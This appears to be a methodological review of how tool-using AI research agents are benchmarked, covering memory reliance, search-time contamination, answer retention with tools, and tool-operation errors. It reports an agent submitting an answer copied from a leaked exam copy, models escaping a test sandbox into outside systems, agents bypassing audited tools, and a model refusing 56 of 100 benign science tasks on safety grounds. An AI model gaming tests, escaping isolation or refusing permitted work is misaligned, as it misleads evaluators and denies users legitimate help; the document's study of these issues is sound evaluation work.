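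Prior knowledge is useful in a research assistant. A chemist who suspects which impurity spoiled a reaction will search faster than one who has no idea. Prior knowledge becomes a problem when someone uses a score obtained with web search to predict how an agent will do on questions where its memory cannot help.

### Searching without the supporting documents

BrowseComp-Plus is a version of BrowseComp with its own document library and labels showing which documents support each answer. Fan and colleagues removed those documents, so agents could search as usual but could not find support for the right answer. Six models averaged 6.2% pass@4 in this setting, compared with 26.1% without any tools. MiniMax M2.5 had the largest drop, from 44.5% without tools to 8.0% with search.

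Fan and colleagues conclude that agents guess from memory and use search mainly to confirm the guess, a habit they call "intrinsic knowledge dependence". When the search doesn't confirm the guess, the agents struggle to proceed.

The experiment is better evidence that retrieved documents sway agents than that memory dominates. Agents that trusted their memory over the documents would have kept their remembered answers and scored about 26%, whereas agents that relied entirely on the documents would have scored close to zero, because the library no longer supported any right answer. The actual score was much closer to zero than to 26%.

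The altered library wasn't a neutral control either. It still contained "hard negatives", documents that look relevant but do not help, and the agents could not know that someone had removed the evidence. A researcher who searched a library thoroughly and found no support for a guess would have good reason to doubt the guess.

The prompts also differed. The closed-book prompt asked models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, whereas the default search prompt warned against unsupported speculation. Four of the six models in this comparison normally used that search prompt. An agent that found no support may therefore have withheld a guess it would have given in the closed-book test.

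A better experiment would use the same instructions throughout and add two controls: a search tool that returns nothing and a library with only irrelevant documents. If scores fell just as far with the empty search tool, misleading documents could not be the main cause of the drop.

Fan and colleagues also traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a search result, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. Agents used supporting evidence in only 24.7% to 32.2% of the cases where they retrieved it. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds.

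The origin of a query doesn't show whether the agent was researching or only confirming. Suppose an agent reads two documents, infers a candidate that neither names, and searches for it. This is good research, but the method would count the query as coming from the model. The failure to use retrieved evidence is harder to reconcile with good research, though some documents may have repeated what the agent had already read.

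### Questions about the last 90 days

Fan and colleagues built LiveBrowseComp to prevent models from answering from memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on a fact published in the previous 90 days. Annotators started from recent records of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and avoided events that had made global headlines. One question asks for a software product with a security flaw, with clues that include a World Health Organization report and a Canadian company with a bird in its name.

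Reviewers discarded a LiveBrowseComp question if older pages alone were enough to answer it, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes. Another group of people then solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions they tried and 30% of the BrowseComp questions.

Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, 11 models averaged 35.9%, compared with 64.4% on BrowseComp. Individual models' scores dropped by 13.8 to 35.8 points, somewhat less than the 25 to 40 points stated in the paper's abstract. Agents also took more turns on the new questions and solved few of them after very few searches, whereas they had solved a cluster of BrowseComp questions that quickly.

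People found the two sets about equally hard, so much of the drop plausibly came from models being unable to rely on memory. If copies of BrowseComp's answers are on the web, they could also have raised the older scores.

BrowseComp overstates how well agents search for unfamiliar facts, but it still ranks most of them in roughly the same order as LiveBrowseComp. Fan and colleagues also argue that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance on new questions, and they report a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two benchmarks. Most of the disagreement comes from one model, DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from 11th place on BrowseComp to sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Among the other ten models, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.92, and GPT-5.4, Seed 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 take the top three places on both benchmarks.

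### Finding the answer key

Search-time contamination occurs when an agent's search during a test returns the test question, its source or its answer. Han, Mankikar and colleagues tested three search agents from Perplexity and named the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). In one log, an agent worked out its own answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, found the official answer in a copy of the exam, and submitted that instead.

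Han and colleagues looked for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. They flagged a question if the agent retrieved a page there with the benchmark's name in its address. They flagged about 3.4% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0% to 1.2% from SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions) and 1.9% to 4.2% from GPQA.

Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA had restricted access to their official copies on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded their own copies. Some had removed the canary string, a marker that helps developers keep a dataset out of training data. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews. Leak rates therefore depend on the search tool as well as the benchmark.

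Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond Hugging Face to forums, flashcard sites and exam question banks. They distinguish three types of leak:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** a search returns an address associated with a benchmark or an exam site. A program detects this by matching patterns in the address.
- **Question-context leakage:** a retrieved page contains the question's wording or its specific source material, but no answer. A program finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides it by the question's length.
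- **Explicit answer leakage:** the page contains both the question and its answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges whether they appear together.

The language model found 83.3% of the answer leaks in a small set of cases that people had also labelled, and it raised no false alarms. Most of the experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent that records every search and page visit. The table shows the share of questions on which each type of leak occurred at least once.

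| Question set | Questions | Metadata (%) | Question context (%) | Explicit answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5 | 14.3 | 24.3 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 29.8 | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 48.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The metadata column probably overstates the problem, because the patterns include GitHub, which hosts all kinds of code, and any address containing a word such as "test" or "question". Explicit answers matter most, and they were by far the most common on MedMCQA, whose questions come from Indian medical entrance exams and appear on many exam-preparation sites.

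### How much leaks raise a score

The effect of leaked answers on a score depends on how often the agent finds them and how much they help:

inflation = L × (a₁ − a₀)

L is the share of questions on which the agent finds a leaked answer, a₁ is its accuracy on those questions, and a₀ is the accuracy it would have had on the same questions without the leak. L and a₁ are easy to measure from the logs, but a₀ requires another experiment.

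Han and colleagues gave the agents the same contaminated questions again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points rather than a relative drop, the score on the whole of Humanity's Last Exam would fall by only about half a point (3.4% of questions × 15 points ≈ 0.5). Copies of the questions on other sites could add to this effect.

Wang and colleagues instead compared questions with and without leaks, assuming the two groups were equally difficult. That assumption is doubtful because the leaks were not assigned at random. An agent that is stuck keeps searching, so harder questions have more chances to produce a leak. But familiar exam questions may be easier and more widely copied. The comparison could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect.

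On MedQA, for example, the agent correctly answered 88.0% of the questions with a metadata leak and 92.8% of the others. This is probably because harder questions led to more searches, not because the search results made the agent worse.

On GPQA, the apparent effect of leaks depended on how it was measured. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and repeated the contaminated questions, the accuracy of one agent, Sonar Deep Research, fell. But the agents had done no better on contaminated questions than on the rest, which by itself would suggest that the leaks had no effect.

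Wang and colleagues report score inflation of up to 4% on the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all the questions (24.8%) and on those without a metadata leak (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, which added at most 2.0 points. The rest of the gap could easily be chance, since 20.8% is 16 right answers out of 77. On MedMCQA, a similar subtraction that leaves out only the questions with explicit answers gives about 2.5 points, though in both comparisons the questions left out may differ in difficulty from the rest.

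A high leak rate doesn't necessarily inflate a score by much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It got 99 right with search and 97 without, so search, including the leaks, added only two correct answers.

Agents tend to follow a leaked answer when they find one. On MedMCQA, Tongyi's provisional answers were right 19.3% of the time just before it found an explicit answer and 79.5% of the time on the next turn. Both figures cover the same questions, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the jump. However, Wang and colleagues counted a missing provisional answer as wrong, and the agent might have solved some of the questions anyway.

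A randomised test would give a clearer estimate. For each question with a known leak, a tester could block the leaked pages in a randomly chosen half of the runs and leave everything else the same.

### When finding the answer is the task

Valyu Deep Research, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 MedQA questions. Wang and colleagues then tested it on 100 questions from PubMedQA, which is built from PubMed abstracts. They report leaks on 65 of these in their appendix but give a rate of 78% in their main text.

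It is debatable whether all of these should count as leaks. Finding the source paper is part of the task for many LABBench2 questions, but it would defeat the purpose of SciPredict. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) state in *Benchmark Contamination* that access to an answer contaminates a test only if it lets the system score without using the ability the test is supposed to measure.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

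Developers often report scores both with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that Phan and colleagues collected. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, a gain of 7.9 points, or about 198 questions. Grok 4 had earlier gained 13.2 points from web access, going from 25.4% to 38.6%.

Search may not explain all of Mythos Preview's gain. The agent could also run code, and its harness condensed earlier material so that one attempt could use up to three million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger token budgets raise scores on this exam even without tools.

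Anthropic tried to prevent leaks by blocking known sources that discuss the exam, both in search results and when the agent opened a page. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed every transcript for answers that seemed to come from such sources. Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong.

This rule may slightly understate the model's ability, because the model might have answered some of those questions correctly without the leak. Leaks that the reviewer missed would overstate it. Anthropic could avoid the understatement by repeating each flagged question with the leaked page blocked.

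Mythos Preview is no longer Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, lists Humanity's Last Exam under "agentic search" and has an appendix for the exam's blocklist. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Refusals make some of the scores harder to compare. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% when Artificial Analysis ran the exam, despite refusing 9% of the questions.

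### Keeping the answers out of reach

A blocklist takes little work to set up, and it lets agents use the rest of the live web. But the tester has to know which sites hold leaked answers. Wang and colleagues found a leaked answer on Chegg, a homework site, which a block on Hugging Face would have missed. Blocking all of Hugging Face or GitHub would also cut off datasets and code that a scientific agent may legitimately need.

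With a frozen collection, such as AstaBench's dated library of papers, the tester has to find and remove copies of the questions only once. A frozen collection can also help explain failures. GPT-6.1 Sol missed 34 of the questions in CMASS when it had to search for the evidence, but it got 32 of those right when Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues put the supporting documents in its prompt. Most of its mistakes therefore came from how it found or handled evidence during the search, rather than from an inability to reason from it.

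The main drawback of a frozen document collection is that it makes the test less realistic. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues could keep only questions whose evidence was in their collection, and they changed 180 of the 423 they kept. As the web changes, a frozen collection also becomes less like what scientists search. Freezing the documents does not prevent leaks if the questions came from the same collection, as they did in PubMedQA.

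One compromise is to limit searches to pages published before a benchmark's release. When Han and colleagues tested this, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, which suggests that pages published after the release had helped. But the filter relied on dates in page metadata, so undated pages could get through. A date limit also cannot exclude questions that were online before the benchmark existed, as many medical exam questions were.

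An agent cannot find a public copy of private questions, at least at first, but the papers they are based on may be public. Each search can also send part of a question to an outside company, and Han and colleagues warn that shared search logs can spread the questions further.

New questions, like those in LiveBrowseComp, become easier to answer without searching as models learn more recent facts. One example from the benchmark's construction is about a film released in March 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1's training data extends to June 2026.

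Combining new questions with a frozen collection would leave few opportunities for leaks in a test of scientific research. Testers evaluating a commercial product on the live web have to rely on blocklists and transcript reviews. Even a test without internet access can leak if the isolation fails. Angulo and colleagues report that in July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside systems. The testers had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings, and investigators disagree about whether the break-in reached an answer key.

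Angulo and colleagues argue that a benchmark's creators cannot certify it as free of search-time leaks, because a leak depends on what the agent does in a given run. Whoever publishes the score should therefore report what the agent could access and whether anyone checked the transcripts. An audit of system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations found 21 documents describing tests in which the system could have obtained answers from outside its weights, but only one fully reported how the testers had controlled for this.

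## Do tools correct more answers than they spoil?

Even when no search result gives away an answer, the gain from tools is the number of answers they correct minus the number they spoil. An agent that gets 20 more questions right with tools may have corrected 20 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 60 and spoiled 40. In the second case, a user who turned the tools on would get wrong answers to 40 questions that the model had answered correctly without them.

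Testers can tell these cases apart by matching the two sets of answers question by question. A kept answer is right both with and without tools, a gained answer only with them, and a lost answer only without them. Retention is the share of answers right without tools that stay right with them:

retention = kept / (kept + lost)

### Counting answers with a geochemistry simulator

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) applied this count to agents that use PHREEQC, an open-source program that simulates chemical reactions in water. The benchmark has 200 four-option questions based on 21 simulated scenarios. Each question asks for a quantity that PHREEQC can calculate, such as pH or the concentration of a dissolved substance. Without tools, the model gets only the question and the options. With tools, the agent has up to 24 steps to write an input file, run the simulator, read the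 output and save its answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 got 84 questions right without tools. The table shows what happened to all 200 when it had the simulator.

| Claude Opus 4.6 | Right with tools | Wrong with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right without tools | 70 (kept) | 14 (lost) |
| Wrong without tools | 97 (gained) | 19 |

Opus got 167 questions right with tools (83.5%), and its retention was 70/84 (83.3%). It gained about seven correct answers for each one it lost, so the simulator clearly helped overall.

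Zhang and colleagues treat the lost answers as harm, writing that, for weaker models, adding tools was "converting capability the model already had into errors". This assumes that a right answer without tools shows that the model could solve the problem, which is doubtful on a four-option test because the model may have guessed.

### How many of the lost answers were lucky

The correction for guessing gives a rough estimate of how many answers Opus knew. If it guessed at random whenever it did not know the answer, its score of 42% means that it knew (0.42 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 23%, of the answers, which is about 45 questions. It would have guessed on the other 155 and got about 39 right by luck.

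With the simulator, Opus failed on 19 (16.4%) of the 116 questions it had got wrong without tools. If it failed equally often on the 39 questions it had got right by luck, it would lose about six of them. Those losses would not count as harm from the simulator, because the original answers were only lucky guesses. The remaining losses, about eight, would be among the 45 questions it had got right without luck.

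The table repeats the calculation for the other models that gained overall from this version of the simulator. The sixth column shows how often each model was right with tools on the questions it had got wrong without them.

| Model | Kept | Lost | Gained | Retention (%) | Right with tools on the other questions (%) | Estimated lucky answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 | 14 | 97 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 6 |
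| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 10 | 104 | 86.5 | 82.5 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 19 | 110 | 64.8 | 75.3 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 24 | 77 | 56.4 | 53.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46 | 32 | 62 | 59.0 | 50.8 | 20 |

By this estimate, luck accounts for about 68 of the 99 lost answers. GPT-5.2 has the lowest retention, but it scored 27.5% without tools, barely above chance. About seven of its correct answers probably came from knowledge and another 48 from guessing, so there was little knowledge for the simulator to spoil.

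The estimates are rough. For GPT-5.4, they leave seven losses to explain, but imply that it got only about five answers right without guessing. The models also chose some letters more often than others. Sonnet chose C for 101 questions, although C was right for only 48. This hardly changes the odds of a lucky guess, because the right answers are spread fairly evenly over the four letters. It would be a more serious problem if a half-correct method led a model to a wrong option, as on Rithvik's barrier problem.

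Retention is also close to each model's success rate with tools on the questions it got wrong without them. For Opus the two figures are almost identical, so a right answer without tools did not predict a right answer with them. This would happen if the agent relied entirely on the simulation and never compared the result with what it already knew. Retention would then mostly measure the agent's accuracy with tools. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT models are less stable than Claude models when given tools, but the GPT models were also less accurate with tools on the questions they had previously got wrong.

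### Longer reasoning, output format and step limits

A simulator may be unnecessary if a model can reach the same answers by thinking for longer. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the models without tools, both with an immediate answer and with written reasoning. They also gave the agents the simulator's output in two formats.

| Correct answers (%) | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | Simulator with outline | Simulator with pasted output |
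|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0 | 38.0 | 83.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 43.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 35.0 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5 | 34.5 | 54.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 54.0 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.5 | 40.5 | 23.5 | 47.0 |

Written reasoning raised or lowered scores by at most eight points, and no model scored above 43% without the simulator. The simulator, PHREEQC, uses a database of measured constants. A model without tools would have to remember those constants and then calculate precisely enough to choose between four plausible numbers.

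For most of the models, this was a weak test of longer reasoning. Sonnet's output grew 140-fold, but only to about 1,100 tokens per question, and the GPT models wrote fewer than 400. McFadyen and colleagues found that closed-book scores on another exam were still rising at far larger token budgets. Gemini 3 Flash provides a better test because it used about 26,000 tokens per question. It still got only 40.5% right.

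The format of the simulation output affected some models more than others. One simulation can produce more than 800,000 characters of text. In the outline format, the agent receives a list of section headings with line numbers and requests specific lines. In the other format, the harness pastes the output into the model's input, cutting out the middle if the output exceeds 100,000 characters.

The three strongest models did slightly better with the outline, by one to five questions, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 did worse with it, by 7.5 and 9.5 points. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the outline runs, GPT-5.2 scored within two points of its original result, so its gap is probably real. With pasted output, GPT-5.1 lost 26 answers instead of 32. Its retention therefore depends on how the harness presents the results, even with the same questions and simulator.

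The simulator lowered the overall score only for Gemini 3 Flash with the outline. The model typically made nine file-read requests per question, compared with two when it had pasted output, and these used up its 24 steps. It reached the limit without answering on 117 questions and gave an unreadable answer on another 32. It got 47 of the 50 readable answers right. These may have been the easier questions, but most of its failures were missing answers rather than wrong ones.

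Stronger models can run out of steps or time too. On a sample of 50 questions, Sonnet scored 80% in the harness built for the benchmark and 60% in Claude Code. Half of its 20 errors in Claude Code were runs that ended without an answer.

### Tools on questions with laboratory evidence

The simulator can calculate the answer to every PHREEQC question. Tools can add less when the question already contains the evidence, as in *Science Edge Evaluation*. Its 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science include laboratory results such as spectra, gel images and microscope pictures.

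Without tools, 28 models scored between 16.3% and 54.9%. All eleven that also took the test with tools scored higher with them, but GPT-6 Astra answered only one more question correctly, while Qwen3.8 Flash answered 99 more. The best score, from Gemini 4 Argon, which had search but no code interpreter, rose from 54.9% to 56.1%.

For every answer that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, a language model examined the agent's log and made an initial judgment about whether search or code had played a substantial part. Experts then reviewed these judgments.

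| Changed answers, 11 models | Corrected | Spoiled | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to tools | 708 | 250 | +458 |
| Not attributed to tools | 442 | 431 | +11 |
| All changes | 1,150 | 681 | +469 |

The second row has nearly equal numbers of changes in each direction, as one would expect from asking a model the same questions twice. This suggests that the attribution is roughly right overall. In that row are 63% of the spoiled answers, which had no clear connection with tools, so counting all 681 as harm would seriously overestimate it.

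Of the corrections attributed to tools, 48% came from looking up a fact and 37% from using code to examine an image, for example by measuring something in it. Most of the others came from checking an interpretation against another source. Only 4% came from calculation, and one correction came from finding the answer directly.

Almost half of the answers that tools spoiled (48%) involved poor use of evidence. Typically, the agent gave too much weight to something it had found online and too little to the experiment in the question. In another 25%, it chose an unsuitable action, such as the wrong image-processing method. In 17%, it misread a result or made a coding error, and in 11% it kept working unproductively or failed to stop.

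The totals combine models with very different results. Gemini 4 Argon corrected 58 answers and spoiled 45, but the reviewers attributed only four of the corrections and one of the spoiled answers to tools. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a gap of 13 or more would occur about one time in four. The rise in the best score is therefore poor evidence that search helped that model.

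GPT-6 Astra has the opposite pattern. The reviewers attributed 42 corrections and 20 losses to tools, but its total score barely changed because there were also 11 corrections and 32 losses that they did not attribute to tools. Chance is unlikely to explain that second imbalance. Something else about the run with tools may have lowered accuracy, or the reviewers, who knew the right answers, may have been more willing to credit tools for corrections than to blame them for losses.

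Some of the gains may also come from differences between runs, and *Science Edge Evaluation* acknowledges that the interfaces may have differed. GPT-5.5 got 461 questions right in one saved closed-book result and 477 in another, and its published gain of 85 questions is measured from the lower one. Qwen3.8-Max got 524 right in one run with tools and 534 in another. These differences of 16 and 10 questions are close to Gemini 4 Argon's whole gain of 13.

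A separate test removed the images and left the text of each question unchanged. Every model's accuracy fell, and the average dropped from 35.5% to 21.0%. For ten models, details such as the formatting of options also differed between the two versions. Only 9.2% of responses pointed out that an image was missing and declined to answer, although the prompt did ask for an answer.

Some right answers must therefore have come from clues in the text, general knowledge or luck. Models also differed in how often they guessed. Without images, Gemini 4 Argon declined to answer 0.8% of the questions for this reason and got 31.4% right, whereas GPT-6 Astra declined 48.0% and got 19.9% right. A model that guesses more often has more lucky answers to lose, so comparing retention between models can penalise it.

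### When tools do harm

Other studies also find that tools spoil some answers even when overall accuracy rises. *ReVision* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B on 11,572 questions about images, with and without web search and Python. With tools, accuracy rose on all six benchmarks, and from 57.8% to 60.1% overall, but 9.7% of the questions went from right to wrong. These figures imply that about 12% went from wrong to right and that retention was about 83%. On the 2,785 questions about Earth science, accuracy rose by 2.9 points, while 7.5% went from right to wrong.

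Pan and colleagues suggest how tools could do real harm. With tools, the model wrote 60% to 90% less reasoning per turn, so it may have relied on search results instead of studying the image. They also combined pairs of runs on the Earth science questions. A run with tools paired with one without scored 69.4%, and two runs with tools scored 68.9%. If tools had often spoiled answers the model could reliably reach alone, adding a run without them should have helped more. The difference between the two pairings was larger for Kimi K2.5, at 1.9 points.

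Harm is easier to show when the total score falls sharply. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) added distracting text to school-level mathematics problems and gave three models a calculator. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 76.6%, and two Qwen3 models also lost more than 14 points. These models are well behind today's best. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, the same models lost no more than 2.5 points when given tools.

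They added the parts of the tool system one at a time to locate the loss. Changing the prompt to the format used for tool calls lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 4.0 points. Adding a dummy calculator that returned nothing useful lowered it by another 37.9 points, and replacing the dummy with a working calculator recovered 27.8. The 37.9-point drop probably exaggerates the harm from calling tools, because an agent can go wrong by treating a broken calculator as a working one. Khoeurn and colleagues avoided this problem with a read-only substitute that still returned useful information. Search can also hurt performance. When Fan and colleagues removed the supporting documents from a library, agents that searched it did worse than models with no tools.

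In science, the effect of tools depends on the task. *ChemToolAgent* (2024) found that chemistry tools improved results on specialised problems but not on general chemistry questions, where most errors were in reasoning. On Jeong's unsolved biomedical questions, GLM-5.1's score for mentioning the required facts was 32.5% with tools and 40.2% without them. Its score for citing real evidence, where database access should help most, was also lower with tools (17.1%) than without them (19.3%).

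### Why both conditions need repeated runs

A single run in each condition cannot separate harm from luck on a particular question. Let pᵢ be the probability that a model answers question i correctly without tools, and qᵢ the probability with them. If the runs are independent, the expected number of lost answers is

expected losses = Σ pᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

If the tools have no effect, qᵢ = pᵢ for every question, but the sum is still above zero unless the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. A question that it answers correctly half the time counts as lost in a quarter of such comparisons and as gained in another quarter. Tools do harm on a question only if qᵢ is lower than pᵢ, and estimating both probabilities takes several runs with tools and several without.

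This effect can be large. Zhang, Qomi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 four times with the simulator and the outline. It got 42 of the 200 questions right every time and 40 wrong every time, and its answers to the other 118 varied. Their counts imply that, for two of these runs picked at random, about 32 questions would be right in the first and wrong in the second. GPT-5.1 also got 32 questions right without tools but wrong in its original run with them. That is 41% of the questions it got right without tools, compared with about 32% of those it got right in the first of two runs with tools. Only the difference between these shares suggests that tools did harm, and it could be due to chance.

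Zhang, Qomi and colleagues count gains and losses using a method that comes from comparisons of model versions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two generations of small Llama models 2,000 questions ten times each, and counted a question as changed only if the difference was larger than the variation between repeated answers would explain. By this standard, single runs missed 42% of the real changes, and 25% of the changes they showed were noise. *Beyond the Mean* also notes that when a model nearly always gets a question right, its accuracy on that question can hardly change except by falling. Answers can be lost only on questions that were right the first time, so some decline is to be expected whatever the tools do.

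Total scores also vary. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran software agents ten times in each of 12 set-ups. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even with random sampling turned off. On scientific tasks, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that differences between set-ups explained only 39.4% of the variation in scores when failed runs were included.

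Averaging over repeated runs helps testers detect small effects, especially if they compare answers to the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that on a coding test with 164 questions, doing both reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Some studies of tools ask each question only once per condition, including *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), which acknowledges that it cannot estimate variation between runs.

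In *R^2*, Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026) come closer to the right design, though most of their image questions are not scientific. They ran a model several times on each question with tools for cropping and zooming, and several times without. They sorted the questions into those the tools helped, those the tools harmed, those the model could solve either way, those it could rarely solve, and unclear cases. Tools raised average accuracy by 6.2 points, but they clearly helped on at most 12.4% of the questions in each of the seven benchmarks.

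The same design would be feasible for PHREEQC-MCQ-200. Zhang, Qomi and colleagues repeated only the runs with tools, which use far more tokens than the runs without them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used about 22 million input tokens to answer the 200 questions once with the simulator, but only about 39,000 tokens in total to answer them once without it and without written reasoning.

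## Do agents fail at scientific judgement or at operating tools?

An agent with tools can get a scientific question wrong because it operates the tools badly or because it uses them on the wrong thing. In the solvent example, an agent that sends the molecular dynamics program a malformed input file, gets an error and sends the same file again is failing to operate the tool. An agent that runs the program correctly but ranks the solvents by viscosity alone is making an error of scientific judgement.

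Whether an agent fails at judgement or at operating tools affects how much a closed-book test can predict about it. A model that overlooks permittivity will probably do so with or without a simulator, so a closed-book test can detect that mistake, but it cannot show how an agent handles an error message.

### Sending the same failed call again

DISSECT's paired tasks suggested that the problem is operating tools, since some models knew the biology but failed when they had to write code. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied tool operation in more detail. It introduced 1,780 scientific tools, such as functions that calculate a molecule's shape, and a test of 259 tasks in physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences. Each task has one or more sub-questions, and an agent succeeds only if it answers all of them correctly. The last three columns of the table show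 results for agents with tools, divided by task length.

| Success rate (%) | No tools | With tools | Up to 3 steps | 4 to 7 steps | 8 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.3 | 41.3 | 58.8 | 38.4 | 34.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 35.9 | 57.4 | 36.5 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.4 | 23.4 | 44.4 | 25.2 | 7.0 |
| Average of 19 models | 23.3 | 28.3 | 47.4 | 28.0 | 16.4 |

Tools raised scores by only five points on average, although the choice of tasks favoured tool use. Shen and colleagues discarded tasks that four strong models got right more than half the time from the prompt alone, and kept only those that could be completed with the tools.

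Success fell steeply on longer tasks, but failures compounding across steps could explain that, as in AstaBench's ten-step projects. A 47.4% success rate over three equally hard steps implies about 14% over eight (0.474^(8/3) ≈ 0.14), and the average for eight or more steps was 16.4%. The drop therefore isn't evidence that agents become more likely to fail each step as a task goes on. It also doesn't show whether the failed steps involved tools or reasoning, because the results are broken down by task length only for runs with tools.

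The error logs clearly show failures in operating tools. Across 6,617 errors, the median model changed its next action only 32.9% of the time. Otherwise it sent exactly the same call again, almost always with the same result. Retrying the same tool with different inputs worked 6.6% of the time, and switching to another tool or approach worked 15.3% of the time.

Stronger models avoided some of this trouble by calling tools less. GPT-5 averaged 3.4 calls per task, although 79% of the tasks take at least four steps, so it must have done many steps in its own reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.6 calls and often got stuck in loops. Its chance of recovering immediately after an error fell from 29% early in a task to 10% later. Claude Sonnet 4's chance was 57% at steps six and seven, 9% at steps eight and nine, and 63% at steps ten to twelve, probably varying this much partly because there were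 few runs.

Shen and colleagues also trained two small models on 11,074 examples of scientific tool use. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose by 6.7 points with tools and 4.9 points without them. Much of the gain may therefore have had little to do with operating tools. The smaller Qwen3-VL-4B gained 5.5 points with tools and 0.4 without. Training the 8B model on unrelated tools, such as calendars and file managers, lowered its score with scientific tools by 4.9 points, so practice with tools evidently helps only if the tools suit the task.

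These results don't measure how well agents can find the right tools among all 1,780, because the agents saw only the tools relevant to each task. Choosing from the full set would have required more judgement about what to calculate.

### Ranking experiments by hidden results

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu et al., 2026) tested judgement more directly by asking agents to predict how real experiments turned out. A typical task lists 13 versions of a chemical reaction that differ only in one additive, and the agent has to rank them by yield. It has up to eight hours, a GPU and web access, and can install any software.

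The score is Spearman's rank correlation. With n experiments and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between the submitted and measured ranks of experiment i. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0.

The benchmark has 100 public tasks, based on 85 recent papers in Nature Portfolio journals, and 16 private ones. Tu and colleagues ran 13 configurations of model, harness and reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average on the public tasks, 0.478 after adjusting for which tasks each configuration completed, but it refused 56 of the 100 on safety grounds. GPT-6 Astra, at medium effort, completed all 100 and scored 0.431. Across all scored runs, the median score was 0.40, and the median run ordered 64% of experiment pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

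These numbers depend partly on how Tu and colleagues selected the tasks. They picked 71 of the public tasks partly for difficulty, which they judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's scores in a pilot. An average of 0.4 therefore doesn't estimate how well agents would predict experiments chosen at random from the literature.

### Safeguards and private tasks

Agents could search the web, so they might have found the source papers. Tu and colleagues gave the experiments neutral labels, listed them in random order and kept the results in a separate container that the agents could not reach. They also told agents to use audited tools for all searches and downloads, and to stop if a search exposed a forbidden result. Afterwards, a program scanned every tool output for identifiers of the source study.

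The audited tools recorded requests but did not block them. Almost a quarter of runs sent at least one request outside these tools, usually to download software. The scan flagged 110 of the 1,300 public runs. Relative to others on the same task, flagged runs scored 0.053 higher than unflagged runs of the same configuration, a small difference that could be chance (p = 0.094).

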